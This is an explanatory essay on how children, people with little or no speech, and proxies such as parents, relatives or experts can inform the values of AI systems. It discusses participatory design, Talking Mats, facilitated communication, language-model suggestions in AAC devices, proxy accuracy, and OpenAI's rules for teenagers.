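Children are usually involved only briefly. In 58% of the 272 papers, researchers evaluated a product at only one point in time, although longer studies have become more common. Lehnert and colleagues cite research which found that children actively contribute ideas at the start of a project, but that adults treat them mainly as ordinary users during evaluation.

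Teleman and colleagues rated their 38 studies on psychologist Roger Hart's eight-rung ladder of participation. Adults consult and inform children on the fifth rung, and start the project but share the decisions with them on the sixth. The average was 5.4, with no clear improvement over 12 years. The average overstates participation, because the reviewers had excluded studies below the fourth rung. Studies that developed a tool or service scored lower than those that only explored young people's views, so participants had less influence in the studies most likely to produce something other children would use. One researcher did most of the scoring, so small differences may not mean much.

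Gavin Sim, a researcher in child–computer interaction, describes an example from his own work. Children in Britain took part in one session to design a game that would teach children in Uganda to wash their hands. The British children would never need the game themselves, and they had only a short introduction to life in Uganda, where access to soap and water is different. The Ugandan children had no say in what the game was for, and they tried it once the researchers had built it. They found it fun, but only a small group played it, and Sim doubts that it changed anyone's habits. The team left the game, the tablets and some solar chargers with a school, which later sold them.

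### Sim's three challenges

Sim uses this case to argue that researchers should not describe a single session of collecting ideas as participatory design, because the children in it are informants who don't take part in decisions. Such a session may still reveal a concern that adults had missed, but what it is called affects how much credit an organisation can claim. A company that advertises a chatbot as "designed with children" should be able to list the decisions that children made.

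Sim's second challenge to researchers is to develop methods that fit companies' schedules. Children spend much of their time on products such as YouTube and Fortnite, which apparently succeeded without children as full design partners. Sim asks whether participatory design, after twenty years of research, has improved the technology children use, and finds little documented evidence that it has changed industry practice. He concedes that companies don't always publish their methods, so researchers are partly guessing.

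Popularity is a weak test, however, because a game can succeed by being hard to stop playing. Sim himself cites research on addictive play and lost sleep. Participatory design with children has also contributed to products. Kidsteam worked on an international digital library of children's books and on a US government website that gives ten-year-olds passes to national parks. 5Rights Foundation's *Engage and listen to the views of children in product development* describes YOLO, a robot for creative play, as the result of a two-year project in which children took part in every stage and helped decide how the robot behaved.

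These examples show that children's involvement can lead to working products, but not that the products are better than what adults would have made alone. A developer could test this by giving the same brief to two teams, only one of which includes children, and asking a new group of children to try both results. Schedules may also be less of a problem with a chatbot, because a developer can revise its written rules after release.

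Finally, Sim questions whether researchers should involve children at all if taking part brings no tangible benefit and has no effect. Sessions in schools take time from lessons, and the main beneficiary may be the academic who publishes the results. Researchers often say that the children learned something, but rarely measure it. Sim admits that in one of his own studies he claimed to have taught children about other cultures without testing whether he had.

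Defenders of participatory design can appeal to children's right to be heard, which doesn't depend on useful results. But that right supports Sim's demand that somebody should be able to use what the children say, because a workshop whose results nobody uses gives the children's views no weight.

### Questions to answer before starting

Researchers have developed several procedures to reduce these biases. CHECk, which Janet Read and colleagues published in 2013, consists of two lists of questions. Before a project begins, the team writes down what it wants to design, with what technology and with which children, and gives a reason for each choice. The Belgian team gave both an "excuse" and an "honest" answer for each choice. Its excuse for choosing children aged 9 and 10 was that children at that age become more influenced by their peers and start using social media. The honest answer was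 that one researcher needed another case for a PhD on the same age group.

The second list covers why the project exists, who pays for it, what might happen in the long run and what the researchers might publish. For each question, the team writes one answer for itself and one for the children, so that the children can give informed assent.

Van Mechelen and colleagues reviewed the tool and found four problems:

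- It sets out what to tell children, but not how to tell them.
- It doesn't separate the values of the project from the personal values of the people working on it.
- It doesn't allow for values that change during the project.
- Only the adults examine their values, and children get no chance to state or negotiate theirs.

To address these, the team added a partly fictional story about Miss Anneleen, a teacher whose pupils don't get along. The children discussed her problem, and their drawings shaped the next part of the story. Van Mechelen and colleagues report that the story involved the children and brought out their values, as in the argument about the PlayStation. They also recognise the paradox of using a "half lie" to make research more open, since some children asked whether the story was real.

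The case supports CHECk as a way of making adults think, but it is weak evidence that children understood more. It had no comparison group that heard a plain explanation, and three of the paper's six authors had helped to create the tool. The team also planned to be less than fully honest with the children. According to the written answers, it would tell them that the project was meant to improve the atmosphere in class, but not about the PhD. It would also tell them that the university paid the researchers, although a Flemish government agency funded the project.

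### Giving ideas an equal chance

Other procedures apply when adults sort the results. Read, Fitton and Horton (2014), in *Giving Ideas an Equal Chance*, argue that children can't properly agree to take part unless researchers can explain how they will use the children's ideas, so the process must be fair and simple enough to describe. They tried two versions of their method, TRAck (tracking, representing and acknowledging), with 84 children. It made the researchers examine the designs carefully and produced useful ideas, "although these were maybe not the most imaginative". A fair procedure can thus still favour conventional ideas, which is a drawback for anyone looking for values that adults had not considered.

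A simple rule is to keep the best idea from each child's design, so that every child is represented, however quiet they were in the session. But adults still judge which idea is best, and the rule doesn't show how many children had the same idea.

The water-bottle study used a retrospective method called RAId. After proposing their products, the investigators compared them with the teenagers' designs and noted when, and how often, each idea had come to mind. They found core ideas, add-ons and novel ideas, which each needed different treatment. For a chatbot, a similar record could show whether the developer had kept the children's core concern or merely added a decorative feature from one of their drawings.

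For projects with several sessions, Read and colleagues tracked ideas in a spreadsheet with a column for each session and a row for each idea. They marked a returning idea in the new session's column on its original row, and gave each new idea a new row. Of the 11 groups designing outdoor games, four mostly kept their early ideas, three mostly replaced them, and four did some of each. One group carried no ideas from one session to the next, starting with a guessing game played with stones and ending with a phone game about collecting and breeding animals.

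Tracing an idea shows whether children kept or dropped it, but not why. They may return to an idea because it matters to them, or because last week's drawing of it is still on the table. They may also drop an idea but keep the value behind it. A group might give up its robot and then its app, but insist each time that the design must ask permission before taking a photograph. Researchers looking for values would need to trace the children's reasons as well as their inventions.

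### Reporting back

*Reporting Back in HCI Work with Children* (Read, Sim and colleagues, 2022) discusses what to tell children after a session of human–computer interaction (HCI) research. The aim is to explain, in a form they can understand, how their work contributed to the results, as the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child requires. Reporting back could also improve the data if it happened early enough for children to correct researchers' misreadings. Sim notes that after a single session, researchers may only be able to say that the children's ideas could help future work. Telling them this is still better than letting them expect a product.

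Some evidence suggests that children value hearing what happened to their ideas. Former Kidsteam members often explained their good memories by naming a feature or product in which they could see the team's ideas. This doesn't show that reporting back reduces bias, and reporting only the ideas that were used could make a poor process look fair.

*Child Centred Ethics (CCE)* (Read, Horton and colleagues, 2025) offers questions and solutions for each stage of a project, from the first plan to reporting the results to the children. Researchers can use them alongside an ordinary ethics review. Sebastian, Tikkanen and colleagues have since applied the framework to twelve projects in Finland, the UK, India, Japan and the USA, each lasting two to four years. Fitton, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe ethical tensions in school research that published accounts often overlook, so practice is probably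 messier than the literature suggests. This kind of reflection is good at finding problems, but establishing whether a remedy works would require comparing projects that used it with projects that didn't.

Spending more time working together may help as much as any checklist. Yip and colleagues compared the Seattle team's ninth and thirtieth sessions and found that by the thirtieth, adults and children had grown closer and shared the work more evenly, though adults still mostly led. But the researchers chose these two sessions because they contrasted, and the children built models in one and evaluated a program in the other, so the task may explain part of the difference.

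### The same biases in preference data

Most of these biases have counterparts in how developers collect preference data from adults, but the two practices have different strengths. Annotators judge answers separately, so they can't copy a friend or worry about being laughed at. They also see standard instructions, which makes it easier to test whether the wording affects their judgments. A design researcher can ask what a child meant and notice when the child rejects the whole task, but the usual way of training a reward model doesn't allow for either.

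| Bias | Design with children | Preference data | Where one practice does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Schools, university teams and personal contacts | Paid platforms and labelling companies, with no known under-18s | Some preference datasets include subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Design sessions do reach children |
| Framing | Briefs, props and stories | Labelling guidelines, and answers written by models | Children can change or reject the task. Standard wording is easier to test |
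| Power | Adults run the session, and leaving is awkward | Staff audit annotators and can remove them | Neither controls it well, though some design researchers look for signs of reluctance |
| Group influence | Copying, dominant children and fear of ridicule | Little, because annotators work separately | Preference data |
| Selection | Adults keep the ideas that look useful | Developers may filter out inconsistent annotators, and one score hides disagreement | Design, if researchers trace the ideas they drop |
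| Interpretation | Adults infer values from drawings and remarks | Developers infer preferences from choices, often without reasons | Design researchers can ask what a child meant. A scoring formula treats every choice alike |
| Stopping early | Many children contribute only once | The usual process has no step for reporting back | Design, if researchers report back |

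## People who communicate with little or no speech

A child who can talk can correct an adult who misreads a drawing. Someone with little or no speech has to make the correction by the same slow or ambiguous means as the first answer, often through another person or a machine. A developer therefore needs to know how much the person can communicate and how much of the message is their own.

Researchers often miss people who speak little or not at all. In *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?*, Baillargeon, Yoon and Zhang (2024) reviewed 84 papers on social technology for autistic and other neurodivergent people. They point out that support centres tend to put forward their "prime subjects" when researchers ask for participants. This can leave out people who speak little, although many of them rely on technology to communicate.

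### Boards, books and speaking devices

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the symbols, boards and devices that supplement or replace speech. The simplest aid is a board or book with a grid of pictures, symbols or words. The person points with a finger, a fist or their eyes. If they use their eyes, a partner holds the book at eye level, follows their gaze and reads out the symbols in that area until the person confirms one. An electronic device holds a larger vocabulary and speaks the chosen words. Some people operate it by touch, and others with an eye tracker or a single switch.

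A board can convey only what somebody has put on it. A girl whose book contains "happy", "stop" and "mum" can show that she likes a chatbot, but not that it should keep her secrets from her mum. People who can spell don't have this limit, but spelling is slow. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while some people produce text at about 2. At those rates, a 100-word opinion would take 40 seconds to say and 50 minutes to type. *I, Robot?* (2025) gives a more typical typing rate of 12 to 18 words a minute, or six to eight minutes for the same opinion. Spelling is also tiring, so someone with a lot to say may give a very short answer.

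Even a yes or no can be hard to interpret. In *On Power and Participation*, Vasalou, Ibrahim and colleagues describe four short sessions with each of two girls, aged 6 and 11, who had severe cerebral palsy and used symbol books and eye-controlled devices. The researcher told each girl a story about a child who struggles to find words on her computer, then asked about the girl's own device. One girl, Danielle, indicated that hers was not boring. When the researcher asked whether it was fun, Danielle looked at the "yes" symbol but shook her head. The researcher kept asking until they settled on "fun".

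Danielle may have misunderstood the question, grown bored with it, or found the device both fun and boring. One of the girls also wanted neither to "play some more" nor to "stop". Perhaps neither answer fitted, which is a different problem from children sometimes saying yes to please an adult. Recording Danielle's view as unresolved would be more honest than recording it as "fun".

The researcher was also the girls' speech therapist, which helped her read their signals but gave her more power over them. When Danielle's feeding pump beeped, the researcher asked "Shall I have a look?" and dealt with it without waiting for a reply. Afterwards she became more directive. She had earlier been open to other responses, but now expected Danielle to choose between two symbols.

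The girls had more control when they changed the activity. The other girl, Abigail, was supposed to try out a new screen layout, but she used it to start a game of pretend cooking. She had the device tell the researcher to put the dirty dishes in the oven, and became livelier as the game grew sillier. Vasalou and colleagues had treated such moments as peripheral to the project, but later concluded that the moments showed what mattered to the girls, including play and doing things for themselves.

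They had made the same mistake in a separate project on a reading app for four boys who struggled with reading. They asked the boys about their favourite books, although the boys rarely read any. When one boy exclaimed "I invent games!", the researchers still kept to the plan their funder had approved. These are small cases that the researchers interpreted themselves. Still, a developer who asked Abigail only whether an assistant was easy to use would not have learned that she wanted to joke with it.

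### Sorting pictures on a mat

Talking Mats, a picture-sorting interview from the University of Stirling, lets people express opinions without composing sentences. In the version for people with dementia, the interviewer lays out a textured mat with happy, not sure and unhappy faces along the top. The interviewer hands over one picture at a time and asks an open question, such as "How do you feel about reading?" The person places the picture under a face, or shows by word, look or gesture where it should go. At the end, the two go over the mat together and the interviewer photographs it.

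A developer could make pictures of an assistant giving reminders, chatting or phoning a relative, but would need to test them first. In a pilot by Murphy, Gray and Cox (2007), in *Communication and dementia*, one woman thought the road in the picture for "trips" was a snake. She refused to put the picture under "happy", although she enjoyed trips.

In the main study, 31 people with dementia discussed their lives in an ordinary conversation, a structured conversation and a Talking Mats interview. Three raters watched the videos and scored each person's understanding, engagement and ability to stay on topic, as well as how well the researcher understood them. The threshold for effective communication was 12 out of 16. People in the early stage passed it with every method. People in the moderate stage passed it only with the mats, averaging 14.5. People in the late stage averaged 10.5 with the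 mats, which was better than in conversation but below the threshold, and individual scores ranged from 5.3 to 14.9.

These results suggest that the mats make it easier to follow a conversation, but they don't show that the answers were accurate. Someone who confidently puts a picture in the wrong place could still score well. The raters also knew which method they were watching, and one of them had conducted the interviews. They agreed on only 54% of scores before discussing them and on 92% afterwards.

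Results for people with intellectual disabilities are similar. Murphy and Cameron (2008), in *The effectiveness of Talking Mats with people with intellectual disability*, tested 48 people and judged that 30 used the mats effectively. Those with better comprehension tended to do better, so the method is least helpful to people with the poorest comprehension.

There is less evidence about reliability. *Appraising the quality of tools used to record patient-reported outcomes*, a systematic review of questionnaires for AAC users, notes that nobody had evaluated the measurement properties of Talking Mats with a specific population. *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences* (Collins, Martyr and colleagues, 2023) summarises the closest test, which used a different picture method. In that study, 21 women with severe dementia said how important various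 activities were to them. They answered twice, a week apart, once with photographs to sort and once with only a printed list of the possible answers. They asked for clarification less often with the photographs, but their preferences were no more consistent.

The first randomised trial of Talking Mats also found no clear benefit. Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson (2026), in *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia*, assigned 101 people in Sweden to plan their home care with the mats or in the usual way. Both groups felt highly involved and satisfied, with no significant difference between them.

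This result doesn't show that the mats are useless. Involvement scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement, and the same staff, trained in Talking Mats, held both kinds of conversation. The published figures are also inconsistent. After the first conversation, average involvement was 3.82 with the mats and 3.62 without, a gap of 0.20, but the confidence interval reported beside these averages implies a gap of about 0.05. With the standard errors given, a gap of 0.20 would be close to statistically significant. The trial also measured whether people felt involved, which they can do even if their wishes are recorded wrongly.

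### Prototypes that people can react to

People can show what they want by using, correcting or rejecting a working prototype. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, worked with 11 people with aphasia. They interviewed seven, built four prototypes based on the interviews, and tried these out with eight people, including four of the interviewees.

- The first prototype turned a word or note into a picture, so that the user could check it.
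- The second turned two to four keywords into three possible sentences.
- The third marked likely errors in a sentence and suggested replacements.
- The fourth asked about an experience, such as a holiday, and wrote a summary to use in later conversations.

People's reactions showed what they valued as well as what was wrong with the program. Several liked having three sentences to choose from because it left them in control. One woman wanted the program to begin by explaining that she had had a stroke, since strangers might think she was drunk. Another said that in groups, "People turn to my husband for answers", and hoped to rely on him less. Participants also wanted shorter sentences, though the researchers had already set a ten-word limit.

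The mistakes were informative too. When one woman said "Sunday", the first prototype drew an ice-cream sundae, and she was glad the picture had exposed the misunderstanding. Other errors could have gone unnoticed in a written message. One man said he went to London "for to eat", and the program wrote that he had gone for Eid. A woman who tried to thank a friend for dinner got a sentence about thanking her friend at a diner.

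Mao and colleagues did not measure how often the final messages matched what people had meant. Researchers operated the prototypes over video calls, so the study shows little about how well people could use them on their own. The prototypes also ran on older models, including GPT-3.5, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But one finding from the interviews doesn't depend on the model. After repeated failures to make himself understood, one man would give up or agree with others, even if it wasn't what he meant. His "yes" to a suggested sentence might therefore mean only that he had given up trying to be understood.

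### Helping someone to decide

In supported decision-making, a supporter helps a person understand a choice, form a view and communicate it, but the person makes the decision. The UN's disability committee prefers this approach to guardianship.

Suppose a man with an intellectual disability has to decide whether his phone assistant should tell his sister when he falls. A supporter he has chosen could show him the message his sister would receive, explain both options with pictures, and give him a day to think. The supporter could then check his answer by asking again in a different way, and pass on that answer even if it seemed unwise. If the supporter chose the safer option and reported it as the man's choice, the supporter would be making the decision for him. The committee says people must be able to refuse or change their support, and others must be able to challenge a supporter who departs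 from the person's wishes.

If nobody can establish what the man wants, the committee falls back on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". One objection is that this is substituted decision-making under another name, because somebody else still chooses the interpretation and acts on it.

Defenders can reply that the new standard changes the question and the evidence. Under a best-interests test, the sister could argue that the alerts would keep her brother safe. The new standard would require her to point to signs of what he wants, such as whether he usually welcomes her help or hides his falls from her, and others who know him could dispute her account.

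This is a real difference when there is plenty of evidence about the person. When there is little, interpreters will tend to fill the gaps with their own opinions, and the objection is largely right. Relatives who decide on someone's behalf face the same difficulty, and in cases of dementia, people may also disagree about whether past or present wishes should count. A developer should therefore label an interpretation as such and record the evidence and the interpreter's name, so that a guess is not mistaken for the man's own preference.

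### Facilitated communication

Supported decision-making works only if others can tell the helper's contribution from that of the person being helped. Facilitated communication is the best-known case in which they couldn't tell them apart. A helper supports a disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points at pictures or types. The Australian educator Rosemary Crossley developed the method in the 1970s with children who had cerebral palsy. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought it to the United States around 1990, and it spread quickly among families and teachers of autistic people.

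Facilitated communication assumed that many non-speaking people understood far more than they could show, because they had trouble controlling their movements. With a facilitator, people previously thought incapable of language seemed to write fluent sentences and even poetry. Some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, so courts urgently needed to know who had written them.

The message-passing test is a simple way to find out whether the disabled person or the facilitator is choosing the typed words. The tester shows the disabled person a picture and shows the facilitator a different one, or none, without letting either see what the other sees. The facilitator then supports the disabled person while they type what they saw.

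| Person sees | Facilitator sees | Typed answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Cup | Cup | Nothing about authorship, since either could have supplied it |
| Cup | Hat | Cup | The person supplied the answer |
| Cup | Hat | Hat | The facilitator supplied the answer |
| Cup | Nothing | Cup | The person supplied the answer |

In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 residents of an autism programme in New York State, who typed with the help of nine facilitators. The typed answers were correct only when the resident and the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, some answers named the one the facilitator had seen. The facilitators did not realise that they were guiding the typing. Everyday use resembles the tests in which both people saw the same picture. If the facilitator knows what the person did at school that day, the messages about it will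 be plausible whichever of them is writing.

Other controlled studies mostly found the same. Ralf Schlosser and colleagues reviewed them systematically in 2014 and concluded that the facilitators wrote the messages. In 2018 Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues searched for newer studies and found no new evidence that the disabled people were writing them. Faure, Legou and Gepner, who are more sympathetic to the method, also acknowledge in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (2021) that most validation studies failed to confirm that autistic participants wrote the messages, though they stress that some did.

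Defenders reply that tests are unnatural and stressful, and that people who struggle to find words may fail under those conditions to name even something they know. This could explain some wrong answers, but a person doesn't need a perfect score to show authorship. Suppose someone identifies one of four pictures in each of 20 trials. Guessing would give five correct answers on average, and would give ten or more about 1.4% of the time. Someone who was too anxious to answer in half the trials could therefore still pass by answering the rest correctly. Anxiety also doesn't explain why a person would type the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen.

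They also argue that physical support is meant to be temporary. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* compares the gradual withdrawal of support to the fading of prompts in other autism interventions. Someone who learned to type without help or cues from anybody would show that they could write for themselves. But this would not show who had written their earlier messages, or whether people who still needed a facilitator were writing their own.

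Some newer research looks for the person's contribution in other ways. Faure and colleagues used motion sensors in a single case, and *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that the disabled users influence the style of facilitated writing. Neither kind of evidence replaces message-passing tests, because a person may start a movement that the facilitator then steers towards a letter, and a facilitator may write in a different style for each person without noticing.

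A failed test shows that the facilitated messages are not good evidence of what the person wants to say. The person may still have something to say, but a developer should leave these messages out of any record of what disabled people value. Treating the messages as the person's own words could also do harm, because other people may stop looking for the choices the person expresses without help, using their eyes or a switch.

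### When the helper is a language model

AI raises the same question about authorship in AAC. Devices have long predicted the user's next letter or word, but a language model can offer whole sentences. Frisch and colleagues describe how such a system might draw on the user's past messages, the current conversation, a camera, or the identity of the person the user is talking to. These clues make suggestions more plausible, but they also let the model produce a convincing answer with very little input from the user.

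Unlike a facilitator, software doesn't move the user's hand, and the user can reject what it suggests. But at 2 words a minute, replacing a suggested ten-word sentence takes five minutes, so a tired user has a strong reason to accept one that is nearly right. Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer predictions as they tire.

Trading some control for speed is sometimes reasonable. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites research in which AAC users gave up some control to deliver a joke in time. A joke that comes out slightly wrong does little harm, but a slightly inaccurate version of someone's opinion could end up in a chatbot's rules.

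One summary from the aphasia study shows how a model can add to an opinion. A man described, in fragments, a statue of Mary, candles and praying, and said it was nice. The program titled his account "Spiritual Experience" and called the moment a memorable part of the visit. He was pleased and said it had helped him organise what he was saying. But the words "spiritual" and "memorable" came from the model, and his approval doesn't show that he would have chosen them.

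Personalised models may sound more like the user, but this could make it harder for other people to notice when the model is guessing. *I, Robot?* is one AAC user's account of a model trained on their past speech. Such a model might capture someone's humour and turns of phrase but keep suggesting opinions they no longer hold.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a model's suggestions match what the user means 80% of the time, and the user accepts half of the wrong suggestions and corrects the rest. Then 90% of messages are right, but when the user's opinion differs from the model's guess, only half of the messages express it. The opinions that the model guesses wrong are often the unusual ones that a consultation most needs to collect.

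### Testing who wrote the message

Frisch and colleagues suggest several ways to judge AI-assisted messages. Researchers could measure how close a message is to the intended meaning, count how often users correct suggestions, or check whether the message achieved its purpose. Users could also review their own logs and rate how accurate each message was and how much control they kept. These proposals are sensible, but Frisch and colleagues acknowledge that intent is hard to measure, and the AI features they imagine have not yet been tested with AAC users.

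One weakness of reviewing logs is that people can mistake AI-written content for their own, according to research cited in *Is it Me?* (2026). But *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites a study in which people felt less authorship of their emails as they used more AI suggestions. A person's sense of authorship is therefore some evidence of who supplied the content, but it isn't conclusive.

A closer equivalent of the message-passing test would give the user and the model different information. The user might watch a short film about a lost dog and describe it to someone who hasn't seen it, while the model receives notes about a lost cat. An independent judge would check which animal appears in the final message. The user would repeat the task with other films, sometimes with accurate notes and sometimes with predictions switched off. If the messages matched the notes whether or not the notes were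 accurate, the model would be supplying the content. The researchers should warn users that some suggestions will be wrong on purpose, and spread the films over several sessions.

Opinions need a different test because only the user knows the right answer. Researchers could ask users whether an assistant should tell a parent about a child's secret, first showing a randomly chosen half a suggested sentence in favour and the other half one against. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second ended up in favour, the choice of suggestion would have shifted the result by 30 percentage points. This would measure the model's influence on the group but would not identify which individuals it swayed. To check one person's answer, the researchers could ask again later with predictions switched off, or with pictures of both options.

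Neither Frisch and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Until someone does, a developer asking about values can switch off whole-sentence suggestions for those questions, send the questions in advance and wait for the answers. Slow replies matter much less in a consultation that stays open for a month than at a family dinner, where a delay can spoil a joke.

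## Parents, experts and simulated children as substitutes

Some people cannot answer even with a picture board and a patient listener, and many others could answer but nobody asks them. Developers then tend to rely on a proxy, someone or something that answers in another person's place, such as a parent, a psychologist or a language model playing a child. The best evidence on proxies comes from medicine, where doctors have relied on them for decades and researchers have measured how often they are wrong.

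### Two questions a proxy can answer

Suppose a developer asks a mother whether a chatbot should tell her when her 13-year-old son says he is being bullied. She may think that he would hate this, but that it would be good for him. If she answers as she thinks he would, she is making a substituted judgement. If she answers based on what she thinks is good for him, she is making a best-interest judgement. Either answer is useful, but only if the developer knows which kind of judgement she made.

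Mixing parents' predictions of their children's answers with the parents' own views spoils the data. Suppose 30% of teenagers would want the chatbot to tell their parents, and 80% of parents think it should. If every parent correctly predicted their own child's answer, 30% would say yes. If every parent gave their own view, 80% would. If half of them read the question each way, the result would be 55%, which describes neither the teenagers nor the parents. Researchers can't recover the original figures from the 55% without knowing how many parents read the question each way.

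Dementia researchers have run into this problem with quality-of-life questionnaires. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies, usually relatives, rated the person's life on the same questionnaire. Proxies generally gave lower ratings, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations when they gave their own opinion and 0.25 when they tried to answer as the person would. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average proxy's own opinion falls at about the 30th percentile of self-ratings, and the average attempt to answer as the person at about the 40th. In 11% of the comparisons, it was unclear which perspective the proxies had taken.

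These averages come mostly from different studies using different questionnaires, and only two of the 96 studies collected both kinds of answer. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* made a more direct comparison by putting both questions to the relatives of 63 people in aged care. On both questions, the relatives rated the residents' lives lower than the residents did themselves. A clear question therefore probably narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

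Proxies also find it hard to set aside their own point of view. In *Carers’ interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, carers of people with dementia thought aloud as they filled in a questionnaire, and all said they had answered from their own observations. They judged loneliness by things like how much company the person had had, though one pointed out that someone can be chatting away and still feel lonely. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that people deciding for a partner meant to follow the partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Other proxies don't try to set theirs aside. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of people deciding for a patient focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's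 preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives predicted patients' preferences more accurately when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

To test how well relatives or other representatives can predict a patient's choices, researchers usually ask patients which treatments they would want in an imagined emergency, then ask the representatives separately to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-representative pairs. The predictions were right 68% of the time, when guessing between yes and no would give 50%. Representatives whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

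Later research on dementia found a similar average accuracy, but it gives more reason to think discussion could help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from one study of 14 pairs, in which relatives who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted far more accurately than those who only heard a description. In a study of 300 pairs, relatives had nearly twice the odds of a correct prediction if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care, but a study of 2,750 pairs found no such benefit.

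Most of these studies are about single medical choices, but one that Clayton and colleagues include is closer to a study of values. In that study, 267 pairs rated how much 24 values and preferences mattered to the person with cognitive impairment. Relatives were generally right about which ones were important but underestimated how important 16 of the 24 were.

Accuracy can also look better than it is when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Patient and representative gave the same answer in 96% of pairs. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said yes would have done slightly better. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

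κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The representatives also said yes 97.5% of the time, so p_e = 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, and kappa was only 0.18. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested whether a simple rule could replace relatives. The rule, based on surveys of the American public, predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4%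 of the time. The researchers suspect that these scenarios were easier than the rest, and they had to decide how the rule applied to vague phrases such as "unlikely" to recover.

On average, the rule predicts as accurately as relatives do, but it is wrong about everyone in the minority. In one of the surveys behind it, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so predicting refusal for everyone would be wrong about the other quarter. The rule also depends on researchers having asked adults what they wanted. A similar rule for what eight-year-olds want from chatbots would require asking eight-year-olds first.

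### How well parents know their children's lives

Even parents, who see their children every day, can agree poorly with them about the child's quality of life. Researchers have measured this agreement using the intraclass correlation, which usually runs from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 counting as poor. In *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports*, a study of 103 healthy children aged five to eight, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. Agreement was higher in *Early intervention influences positively quality of life*, where the correlation for overall quality of life was 0.60 among nine-year-olds, most of them born prematurely.

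Parents seem to know less about what happens out of their sight, which often includes a child's conversations with a chatbot. Agreement between the nine-year-olds and their parents was only 0.17 on school. In *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS*, a study of 105 children in Nepal, agreement was 0.61 on physical functioning, 0.19 on social life and 0.17 on school.

Parents' ratings may also reflect how the parents are doing. Among parents of the 103 healthy children, those who rated their own lives higher tended to rate their child's life higher too, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.37. The parents may be projecting, or parent and child may really share good and bad times.

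The direction of the error also varies. *Is there a difference between child self-ratings and parent proxy-ratings*, a review about children with ADHD, found that in eight of twelve studies children rated their lives significantly better than their parents did. But in *Elementary School-Aged Children's and Parents' Report of Health-Related Quality of Life*, parents of the younger children gave higher ratings than the children did. A developer therefore can't correct parents' answers by shifting them all in the same direction.

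Low agreement doesn't prove that the parent is wrong, because young children's ratings are noisy too. The highest correlation two sets of ratings can be expected to reach is:

r_max = √(reliability of child's ratings × reliability of parent's ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that isn't noise. If it is 0.5 for the children and 0.8 for the parents, the expected correlation between their ratings is at most √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if every parent knows exactly how their child feels. The review *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* concludes that children as young as five can report reliably on their own quality of life with suitable questionnaires, and cites guidelines that recommend asking both parent and child where possible.

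None of these studies covered AI. Parents and teenagers might disagree more about a chatbot than about health, since some of the hardest questions are about what the chatbot should tell parents. A developer could test this by asking parents and teenagers the same questions separately, and asking each parent to predict their teenager's answers.

### The experts behind OpenAI's rules for teenagers

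OpenAI relied on experts when it wrote rules for users aged 13 to 17. In December 2025 it added Under-18 Principles to its specification, the Model Spec. They rest on four commitments:

- Teenagers' safety comes before any other goal that clashes with it.
- The model should steer teenagers towards people and services they can rely on away from the screen.
- It should neither talk down to teenagers nor handle them like adults.
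- It should be open about what they can expect from it.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company previewed the principles with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft. The announcement does not mention consulting any teenagers.

Later announcements describe a similar process. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) credits the organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai with helping to shape safety policies for other developers. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) described the principles as informed by "developmental science and guidance from experts". It mentions teenagers as users who have built things with AI. OpenAI has a teen council, but none of the three announcements credits teenagers with shaping the rules, though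 OpenAI may have consulted teenagers without saying so.

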